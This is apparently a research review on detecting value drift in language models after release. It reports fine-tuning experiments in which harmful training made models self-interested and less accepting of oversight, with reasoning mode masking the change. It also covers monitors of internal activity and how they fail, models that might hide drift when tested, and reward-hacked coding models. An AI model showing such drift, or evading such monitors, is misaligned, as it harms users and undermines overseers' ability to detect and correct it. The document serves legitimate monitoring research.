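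Kaplan chose to focus on self-interest and acceptance of oversight after a trial run of seven kinds of behaviour. In that run, training on purely harmful advice made Qwen about 18 points worse on self-interest and 16 points worse on oversight, but its overall score across all seven fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main study so that a chance result in the trial could not carry over into it.

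### Measuring a model that has not changed

Two sets of answers from the same model should show no drift. Kaplan checked this with a null test, in which every model answered every question twice. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. Some differences were up and some down, so they averaged only 0.6 points. Two of the 40 combinations looked like real drift, which is about the number expected by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

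Most of this noise came from the models, which answer differently each time, rather than from the judge. When the judge scored 600 replies again, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Asking more questions would therefore improve the measurement much more than finding a better judge.

The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. For self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. The test was most precise when the model almost always gave the aligned answer, because its answers then varied little. Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 85% with reasoning off, and Llama gave it 63% of the time. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable drift was much larger, at 11 to 23 points.

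The unmodified Qwen's score also varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, although its parameters were identical. In one comparison, a gap of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan left out replies that took no position, many of which were based on a misunderstanding of the question. Someone who monitors a commercial chatbot can't control which server is used, and could easily mistake a difference of this size for a small drift.

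### Advice and self-interest, dose by dose

The table shows Kaplan's results for self-interest alongside those for medical advice. "Drift" is the fall in aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points, and "harmful" is the share of medical answers that the judge labelled harmful. No copies of Llama were trained at 25% or 50%.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning off: drift | Qwen, reasoning off: harmful | Qwen, reasoning on: drift | Qwen, reasoning on: harmful | Llama: drift | Llama: harmful |
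|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 4.7 | 8% | 0.0 | 0% | – | – |
| 50% | 15.0 | 25% | 0.9 | 0% | – | – |
| 75% | 30.4 | 42% | 1.2 | 2% | 18.6 | 26% |
| 90% | 36.1 | 51% | 8.7 | 4% | 26.5 | 40% |
| 100% | 42.9 | 54% | 12.1 | 7% | 30.6 | 53% |

With reasoning off, Qwen's harmful advice and self-interest drift increased together. At a dose of 50%, harmful advice had reached 46% of its final level and self-interest drift 35%. At 75%, the figures were 78% and 71%. Harmful advice was slightly closer to its final level at every dose.

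That lead matters most at 25%. The self-interest drift of 4.7 points was smaller than the test could reliably detect, and Kaplan could not rule out that it was zero. The medical result was much clearer, because the 25% copy gave about 19 harmful answers out of 240 and the 0% copy gave none. A monitor using the medical questions would have raised an alarm at a dose where the questions about values were inconclusive. But this comparison favours the medical questions, because bad medical advice is what the training taught.

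With reasoning on, the same copies of Qwen appeared almost unaffected until 90% of their training answers were harmful. At 75%, Kaplan could say with reasonable confidence that the drift was no more than 3 points either way, and a second copy trained on the same share of harmful answers gave a similar result. With reasoning off, however, the first 75% copy was 30 points worse on self-interest. If a clinic had deployed that copy and then switched off reasoning to save money, the share of harmful medical answers would have risen from 2% to 42%.

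A finer scoring scale did not reveal the hidden drift. Kaplan had another model rate the replies from 1 to 7, but 97% of replies from the 0% copy already scored 7, and the 75% copy averaged only 0.02 points lower.

### Why reasoning hid the drift

Even brief reasoning reduced the drift. In another experiment, Kaplan cut Qwen's reasoning off after a set number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At the 75% dose, self-interest drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens, or a few sentences. Longer reasoning did not clearly reduce it further. At the 100% dose, reasoning for up to 256 tokens removed about half of a 40-point drift. In more than four-fifths of the 256-token runs, the model reached the limit before it finished reasoning.

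The model does not seem to have reasoned its way to a selfish plan and then hidden it. At the 75% dose, the judge found the reasoning aligned in 95% of replies, and it found the answers aligned about as often. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. The opposite was more common at the 100% dose, where 22 of 335 replies had aligned reasoning but a misaligned answer.

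Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training influence its answers again. The third is a ceiling effect, because reasoning also raised the aligned share for the 0% copy, from 84% to 97%, which left less room for differences to show. This effect can't explain most of the result, since the drift at 75% was far larger than the room lost.

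To separate the other two, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler. The first attempt used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the model's answers were about the trip. Meaningless filler, either rows of dots or one repeated sentence, worked better. With it, drift at the 75% dose was about 15 points, compared with 23 points with nothing before the answer and 5 points with the model's own reasoning. So the content of the reasoning evidently matters. Having any text in the reasoning phase may also help, but the effect of filler was clearly distinguishable from zero in only one of four comparisons.

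*SIGMA* (2026), a study of training models to follow a written set of principles, found the reverse pattern. A version of the model trained on examples of reasoning about those principles misbehaved in 3.8% of a set of agent tests with reasoning on and 38.4% with reasoning off. The original model misbehaved about as often either way (79.1% and 84.0%). In both studies, training had its largest effect when the model answered in the same mode as its training examples, which was without reasoning for the harmful advice and with reasoning for the principles. This fits the first explanation best, but *SIGMA* also supports the idea that a model draws on its safety training when it reasons.

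The distinction affects how well the result applies to commercial models, because developers now train many of them to reason. If the first explanation is right, a fault in that training could appear in reasoned answers and be weaker with reasoning off. Kaplan suggests testing this directly by repeating the fine-tuning with reasoning included in the harmful examples. Until someone does, it is sensible to test advice in both modes. Reasoning may also protect larger models less. Kaplan cites work by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on harmful medical advice without reasoning, still gave misaligned answers when it reasoned. However, they used only fully harmful data, and Kaplan's small model also drifted when it reasoned after training on fully harmful data.

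### Financial advice, examples in the prompt, and good advice

Kaplan repeated part of the study with financial advice, comparing copies trained on risky answers with copies trained on prudent ones. Llama became 41 points worse on self-interest, a larger effect than medical advice had produced, which shows that medical advice is not a special case. Qwen became only 6 points worse, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Kaplan tested the financial copies of Qwen only with reasoning on, which may have hidden most of the drift, as it did for medicine.

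Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, written as if Qwen had given the answers itself. Qwen showed no drift on self-interest and gave no harmful medical answers, but it left 46 of the 240 medical questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. With correct examples, it answered all of them. A monitor that counted only harmful answers would have missed this change, even though patients are also worse served when they get no reply.

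Training on correct advice also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Without reasoning, the 0% copy of Qwen had a refusal rate 31 points lower than the original model's, and the rate for Llama's 0% copy was 19 points lower. Their medical answers were still almost never harmful, so anyone relying on medical advice as a warning would have missed the change. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and for Llama the ratings from 1 to 7 moved slightly in the opposite direction, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, other researchers have also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, and a business that adapts a model for its own customers could easily cause it.

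### Looking inside the model

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity, using a method and code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The method covers seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researcher gives the model five instructions to show the trait and five to show the opposite, each combined with 30 questions. The model's activity at one layer of the network is a list of several thousand numbers. Subtracting the average list under one kind of instruction from the average under the other gives a direction for the trait. The researcher then runs 115 neutral prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning. If **h** is the average activity on these prompts and **d** is the direction, scaled to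 length 1, drift is the change in **h** · **d**.

These readings rose steadily as the dose increased. In Qwen, the power-seeking reading had moved 20% of the way from the 0% copy's level to the 100% copy's at a dose of 25%, 49% at 50% and 71% at 75%. Kaplan took the readings from the prompt, before the model had begun reasoning. They showed the drift that reasoning kept out of the answers, and they closely matched the model's behaviour with reasoning off.

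The readings also moved when the training data contained no harmful answers. In Qwen, good advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading roughly twice as much as harmful answers added, yet the copy trained on 0% harmful answers behaved no more selfishly than the original model. The readings are therefore sensitive but not specific. Someone who saw only that the power-seeking reading had risen between two versions could not tell whether the new version sought more power or had just had more training. On some traits, two copies trained on the same data from different random starting points could also differ by about a fifth of the full shift.

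Nghiem and colleagues partly solve this problem by using the pattern across all seven traits. They trained a statistical model to predict a language model's rate of misaligned answers from its seven readings, and tested it on copies saved during training on new datasets. It missed 4 of the 217 copies that had become misaligned and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 that had not. They also trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the sensible answers moved the internal readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the pattern was different, and the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high.

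That accuracy depended on examples of harmful training in a very similar model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their best-performing version to a larger Qwen model, it missed every misaligned copy without recalibration and 16% of them after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the training began. It usually gave no early warning either. In 16 of 24 harmful training runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour. It came earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

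Developers are working on internal measurements that are easier to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Anthropic used the tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that improving and testing methods of inspecting internal activity has become more urgent. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's words may catch fewer faults.

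### The experiment that is still missing

Kaplan's study shows that health questions can measure a planted change with useful precision, and that a single setting can hide almost all of it. The study cannot show that advice would reveal a change in values with another cause. The harmful training taught the models to give bad medical advice, so their medical advice was bound to get worse. Self-interest was the side effect of that training, whereas monitoring advice for drift only works if worse advice is a side effect of changed values.

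The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and Kaplan trained only one copy for most doses. Kaplan did not test a developer's real update, which would combine many kinds of data and several stages of training, and would usually improve the model's medical knowledge at the same time. Kaplan also did not test a model that hides its drift when it recognises a test.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing experiment. The researchers wrote good and bad answers for three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising someone's work and summarising). They then fine-tuned models on the bad answers for one combination of subject and task at a time, and tested them on all twelve combinations. They therefore sometimes measured the advice of models that had been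 trained on a different task.

Misalignment spread more easily to another subject than to another task. Models generally misbehaved most on the task they had been trained on, but a model trained to tutor badly also became worse at giving advice, and vice versa, perhaps because both tasks let the model tell people what to do. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial data, where they could control how similar the tasks and subjects were. Health questions might therefore detect a problem that began with financial advice more easily than one that began with summarising medical records.

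Models also gave misaligned answers more often when a prompt left room for an answer that was harmful but still made sense. An open question about a risky investment leaves much more room for such an answer than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. This is a reason to monitor models with questions that call for judgement rather than questions with one short factual answer.

Askin and colleagues also made models misaligned without giving them any bad answers to copy. They first trained a "teacher" model to misbehave, then used it to train a "student" on harmless prompts. In one version, the student wrote all the answers itself, and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each token. The student still became misaligned, most strongly on the same task as the teacher. Developers often train one model with the help of another, so real drift could plausibly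 arise this way. But the teacher had learned its misbehaviour from bad answers of the same general kind, so this experiment does not show what happens to advice when misalignment has a quite different source.

A fuller test would begin with a problem far from advice, such as rewarding a model for cheating on programming tasks. Researchers would train copies with different shares of rewarded cheating, plus a comparison copy rewarded only for honest solutions to the same tasks. They would use separate questions about honesty and self-interest to confirm how far each copy's values had shifted. They would then ask every copy for health, legal and financial advice, with reasoning on and off, and test it on the same facts to rule out a loss of knowledge. The results would form a table like Kaplan's, but any change in the advice would be a true side effect of training on something else. Advice could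 serve as an early warning of that kind of drift if it worsened even with a small share of rewarded cheating, but monitoring it would add little if the cheating was already obvious from the model's code by then.

Much of the material for this already exists. Wang and colleagues have models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, and Kaplan has published code for running and scoring the tests. Domingues and colleagues paired all but one of their harmful training sets with a harmless version that uses the same prompts. Their benchmark does not measure the quality of advice, but researchers can add new behaviours without changing its code.

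## How small a change can a fixed set of test questions detect?

Kaplan's questions about self-interest could detect shifts of about 3 to 11 percentage points. That is not precise enough for harmful advice from a popular chatbot. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week sent one question each, a one-point rise in the share of harmful answers would add three million harmful answers a week. A canary set should therefore be able to detect a change of about one point, and the number of answers this requires determines much of the set's design.

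### Choosing the questions

Experts should agree on the right answer to every question, because otherwise a change in the score may only reflect a disputed judgement. Kaplan kept a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the aligned answer and the question did not ask a chatbot to do something it cannot do, such as send an email. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives a suitable medical example. A baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care, so leaving this out of a reply about a child's fever is a critical omission.

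Law and personal finance have clear cases too. No competent adviser tells a tenant to ignore a court summons, or someone with expensive card debt to borrow more to bet on one company's shares. Legal and tax questions must name a place and date, because rules differ between countries and change over time. When a rule changes, testers have to remove the question, or a model that gives the new, correct answer will seem to have got worse.

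Each question then needs to be paired with a second question that requires the same knowledge but puts the user's interest in conflict with something else. For example, the user might want to hear a different answer, or a good answer might take more work or lose a sale for the business running the chatbot.

| Subject | Knowledge alone | The same knowledge with a conflict | Source of the conflict |
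|---|---|---|---|
| Health | What can a squeezing chest pain that spreads to the left arm mean? | A man with this pain says he is sure it is heartburn and would hate to waste a doctor's time | Flattery |
| Money | How much interest does a £3,000 card debt at 24% cost in a year? | On a lender's website, a customer with that debt asks whether to take out the lender's holiday loan | Profit |
| Law | What can happen to a tenant who does not respond to a court summons? | A tenant pastes in a long summons and asks for a two-line summary; the deadline for replying is near the end | Ease |

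If only the answers to the conflict questions get worse, lost knowledge is an unlikely cause, although a deliberate change of policy remains possible.

### Asking and grading them

A model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, so each question should be asked in several ways. Kaplan had another model use a checklist to write six paraphrases of each question, then reviewed every paraphrase. Asking a model a question several times in the same wording also provides a null test like Kaplan's.

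Everything else should stay fixed, including the system prompt, the reasoning mode, the length limit, any memory of earlier chats and the temperature (which controls how random the answers are). When Facchini repeated the startup test in 2026, however, some newer models did not allow the same settings. Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did not allow reasoning to be turned off. The 2025 run also had not stored the model name returned with each response, which weakened the evidence about which model had answered.

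Answers can also change during a single run. Facchini measured how much more money models gave to startup founders from elite universities. In one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this preference grew from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second. The increase could be due to chance, because it was one of 32 exploratory comparisons. A monitor can guard against such changes by asking questions in random order and by alternating between the old and new versions of a model while both are available.

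The judge has to stay fixed as well. A commercial model is a risky judge because its provider may change it without notice. An open model that the monitor runs on its own computers is safer. Storing every answer in full makes it possible to regrade them later.

A judge should also consider whether following the answer could harm someone, as well as checking it against a list of errors. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench for penalising only those unsafe statements that clinicians had listed for a particular question, although "there are essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice". A drifted model may well give bad advice that is not on the list.

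### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose the old version gives harmful answers at a rate p₁ and the new version at a rate p₂, and the monitor collects n independent answers from each. An answer is either harmful or not, so the variance of a measured rate is p(1 − p)/n. When we subtract one measured rate from the other, their variances add. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical size by chance, is therefore

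√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

At the 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one. To pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

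n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

For a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, the bracketed term is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. The formula gives about 2,300 answers per version. The table gives other cases.

| Harmful answers, old version | Harmful answers, new version | Independent answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
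| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 4% | 10% | 280 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,100 |
| 20% | 33% | 170 |

The number of answers needed to detect a change depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A rise in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2% and a rise from 20% to 33% both roughly double the odds of a harmful answer, but detecting the second takes about a fourteenth as many answers. If drift multiplies the odds by a similar amount on easy and hard questions, a monitor should favour questions that the current version of the model already gets wrong fairly often. Conflict questions are a good source of these, because the right answer can be indisputable but still hard for the model to give.

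The formula assumes independent answers, but answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this agreement multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With triple the variance, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 6,900 answers per version.

Statisticians write this multiplier as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how strongly they agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). With six paraphrases, a multiplier of 3 corresponds to ρ = 0.4. At that level of agreement, six paraphrases give only as much information as two independent questions, and a hundred would give less than three, so writing new questions helps much more than rewording old ones.

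The test needs more answers if the judge makes mistakes. Kaplan's judge caught 77% of known harmful answers, so a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% would appear as a rise from 0.77% to 1.54%, which takes about 3,000 answers to detect instead of 2,300. Labelling safe answers as harmful has a larger effect. If the same judge also did this to 1% of safe answers, the test would need about 5,700 answers.

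Splitting the results also requires more answers. Testing health, law and money separately, with two kinds of question each, gives six chances of a false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by six, which increases the number of answers needed by about half. Showing that the conflict answers worsened more than the factual ones is harder still, because it means subtracting one measured change from another. If the two kinds of question have similar error rates, the subtraction doubles the variance, so each kind needs twice as many answers.

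### Why both versions should get the same questions

The formula also assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. If both versions answer the same questions, the monitor can compare their answers question by question, so questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise.

Let b be the share of questions on which the answer goes from safe to harmful, and c the share on which it goes from harmful to safe. The rise in the harmful rate is b − c, and the number of questions needed is

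n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

In the earlier example of a rise from 1% to 2%, suppose the new version fails every question that the old one failed, plus another 1% of all the questions. Then b is 0.01, c is zero, and about 780 questions are enough. If only half of the old failures persist, the number is about 1,560. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, it is 2,300, the same as without pairing.

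We can check the first case by hand. With 780 questions, we would expect about eight answers to change for the worse and none for the better. Six such changes would be enough for statistical significance, because six flips of a fair coin all land the same way only about 3% of the time.

Real models will usually fall somewhere in between. Asking each question several times helps show where, because a model that fails the same question every time has a fixed weakness, while occasional failures are partly due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2025), which Kaplan reviews, found that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful.

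### What share of answers is harmful to begin with?

The sample size needed depends on the normal rate of harmful answers, and published rates vary widely. Draelos and colleagues collected 222 questions that patients might type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. They asked four chatbots each question through the public websites in late 2024, and physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An answer counted as unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. Claude gave unsafe answers 5% of the time, and GPT-4o and Llama each did so 13% of the time. The share of answers with any serious problem, including missing information, ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

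Those models are long out of date, and only one physician graded each question. As a canary set, 222 questions asked once would also be too few. Without pairing, they could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the new rate were above about 12%. One model also changed during data collection, which is the kind of change a canary set is meant to detect. Meta replaced Llama 3.0 with Llama 3.1 on its public site, so 15 of the Llama answers came from one version and 207 from the other.

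Figures from 2026 vary even more widely, from at most 0.4% harmful answers for Kaplan's small models trained on correct advice to more than half for the emergencies in the Mount Sinai test. With 240 questions, a model that gives no harmful answers could still have a true rate of about 1.2%. On official rules, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated.

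These tests used different questions and definitions of failure, so they give no common baseline for today's chatbots. A monitor has to measure the normal rate of harmful answers on its own questions. This first measurement should use more answers than later rounds, because even 2,300 answers with a harmful rate of 1% leave the true rate uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points either way.

### Checking again every month

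A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Someone who runs it every month and treats each result separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). With weekly tests, the chance is 93%.

A stricter threshold would solve this but could miss a small, lasting change. Suppose a monitor collects 1,000 independent answers a month, and 1% are normally harmful, for an average of 10 a month. If the alarm goes off only when a month's count reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% a year. But if the true rate rose to 1.5%, the alarm would take eight months on average to go off.

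A cumulative-sum chart, which dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, adds up evidence from month to month. Each month, the monitor subtracts a fixed allowance from the number of harmful answers and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. The allowance lies between the normal count and the count that would cause concern. Here the allowance is 14, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 7.

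| Month | Harmful answers | Minus the allowance of 14 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 17 | +3 | 5 |
| 6 | 18 | +4 | 9 (alarm) |

Three bad months in a row trigger the chart, even though no single month comes close enough to 20 to trigger the simpler rule. The chart has about a 3% chance of a false alarm each year and would take five or six months on average to detect a rise to 1.5%.

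Evaluators should compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the version just before it. If a model got half a point worse in each of six updates, it would end up three points worse, but no single update would stand out.

### Cheaper ways to notice that a model has changed

Running a canary set constantly would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of GPT-4.1 as $12 per million output tokens. At that price, 6,900 answers of 500 tokens would cost about $41 before grading. That is affordable once a month, but running the set every hour would cost more than $360,000 a year.

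The researchers' own method costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it might write, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms. They repeat this several times, average the numbers for each token and compare the averages from two dates. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffle the samples between the two dates many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large.

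This could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation in altered copies of open models. Chauvin and colleagues also used it to monitor 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints appeared to change. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not answer.

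Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for these probabilities by searching for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are practically tied. With the temperature at zero, a model normally starts its reply with the same token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change in the model's parameters tends to break the tie.

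The method uses five such prompts and asks each three times. It needs more than one prompt because an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens would still give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. Over 23 days, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

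A monitor with access to the full text of a model's answers can also compare their style. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of a feature in two samples rather than just the average. The features distinguished one model from another, but that is easier than detecting a small update to a single model.

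None of these methods reveals anything about a model's values, because new chips, a compressed copy of the model or a different system prompt could all change the reply to "x". In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A change detector might have helped to find the faults sooner, but they had nothing to do with value drift.

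The cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a canary set. They cannot replace its regularly scheduled runs, because a company can change the instructions in its consumer app without affecting the endpoint that outsiders check.

### What repeated outside tests have found

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some results improved and others got worse, with large differences in mathematics, coding and answers to sensitive questions. The study also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A change in a few per cent of answers would therefore have been weak evidence that the model had changed.

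Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change in a model whose name stayed the same. Another AI model played a user who believed in conspiracies, showed signs of mania or pursued pseudoscientific theories, and talked to ChatGPT for 20 turns. A judge scored harmful behaviour, such as flattery, bad advice and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the ChatGPT-5 model on OpenAI's developer interface showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly the opposite, while GPT-4o had hardly changed.

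This comparison used only 14 conversations per date, but detecting the reversal of a tenfold imbalance does not take thousands of answers. The change was an improvement and may well have been deliberate, so it is not evidence of value drift, but it does show that a test result can be out of date within two months. Single questions could also have missed how the behaviour changed during a conversation. In the chat product, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end.

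Facchini's study is useful for comparing change with noise. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations in a year, and five weeks later it was 0.38. Over the same five weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17 and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, though only the rise passed the stricter statistical test. Anyone who assumed that every model was as steady as GPT-4.1 would have misjudged the other two.

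Several studies have followed moral judgements across releases. According to Kaplan's review, Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) measured how far models' moral judgements were from people's. The distance fell from 1.1 to 0.8 between the small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, then rose to 1.6 with Llama 3.1. In contrast, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found stable moral profiles on six platforms, with few exceptions.

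Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks related to trust. The average change between generations was well above what they would expect from an unchanged model. But the 36,000 answers were spread over 180 evaluations, so each evaluation had only 200. With so few answers and a score near 50%, a single comparison can reliably detect only a change of about 14 points or more, so the evidence for drift comes from pooling the results.

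These studies all show that released models change in ways outsiders can measure, but none tested whether advice on health, law or money got worse as a model's values shifted.

### The developer interface and the consumer product

Most outside tests use the developer interface because a program can send it thousands of questions. The public uses an app or website, which may add its own instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two using models that OpenAI's documentation presents as equivalents. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour on the developer interface as in the chat product, and the chat product suggested outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and went the other way, so a tester could not apply a fixed correction.

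People can also disagree about the difference. In the election test that NPR reported, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about a third of the time. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web.

A monitor has to test the product itself to find out what the public receives, and this is slow. Research assistants working with Kirgis copied messages into ChatGPT by hand and completed 28 conversations, which contained 560 replies. The practical choice for most outsiders is to run the full canary set through the developer interface and a few hundred of its questions through the product. The smaller sample could detect a fall from 96% to 90% in the share of answers advising urgent care for chest pain, but would probably miss a rise in harmful answers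 from 1% to 2%.

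## Do tests before release catch a shift in values?

Before release, a developer can run a candidate version alongside its predecessor and with the surrounding filters switched off. Outsiders with a canary set usually can't do this. The developer's standard tool is the regression suite.

### How HealthBench grades an answer

The best-known suite for health is OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model has to answer. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, or almost ten per conversation. For the man with chest pain, one criterion might add points if the answer tells him to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points if it recommends an antacid. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets.

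An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose the desirable criteria are worth 20 points in total. An answer that earns 14 but loses 4 for recommending the antacid scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. The overall result is the average score across conversations.

A model can have a good average score and still give a few terrible answers, so OpenAI also reports a worst-of-n score. The model answers each conversation n times, and only the lowest score counts. If a model leaves out the advice to call an ambulance in 5% of its answers, the chance of at least one such failure in ten answers is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the failure rate rises to 8%, the chance rises to 57%. The worst-of-n score makes occasional failures easier to see, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive to a change in the model, because averaging all ten answers uses more of the information.

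HealthBench Professional, which followed the original HealthBench in 2026, tests how well models help clinicians with their work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gains on it predict gains on the company's other tests much better than gains on the original do. OpenAI believes the original is approaching the point where differences between its best models are mostly noise. This is awkward for anyone monitoring advice to the public, because the more informative test covers doctors' questions rather than patients'.

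### A rising average can hide a fall

Most of the points in a health test suite are for knowledge and completeness, and only a few are for the behaviour that a shift in values would change. The table shows an invented suite worth 100 points.

| What the criteria reward | Points available | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete facts | 80 | 48 (60%) | 56 (70%) |
| Urging care when it is needed | 10 | 9 (90%) | 7 (70%) |
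| Admitting uncertainty | 10 | 8 (80%) | 6 (60%) |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 69 |

The new version scores four points higher overall, but it is three times as likely to fail to urge care. A developer who looked only at the total would call this an improvement. To find the decline, the developer would have to score the criteria for urging care separately and compare each score with the old version's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card (a developer's public account of a model's tests and risks) for an August update to ChatGPT. It reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all four variants of HealthBench but did significantly worse on a test that simulates long conversations about self-harm.

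### Counting the answers that change

An average also doesn't show how many individual answers have changed. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a way of evaluating whole AI systems and says developers should report "update drift", among other things. The simplest measure of this drift is the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions. It equals b + c, where b is the share that goes from safe to harmful and c is the share that goes from harmful to safe.

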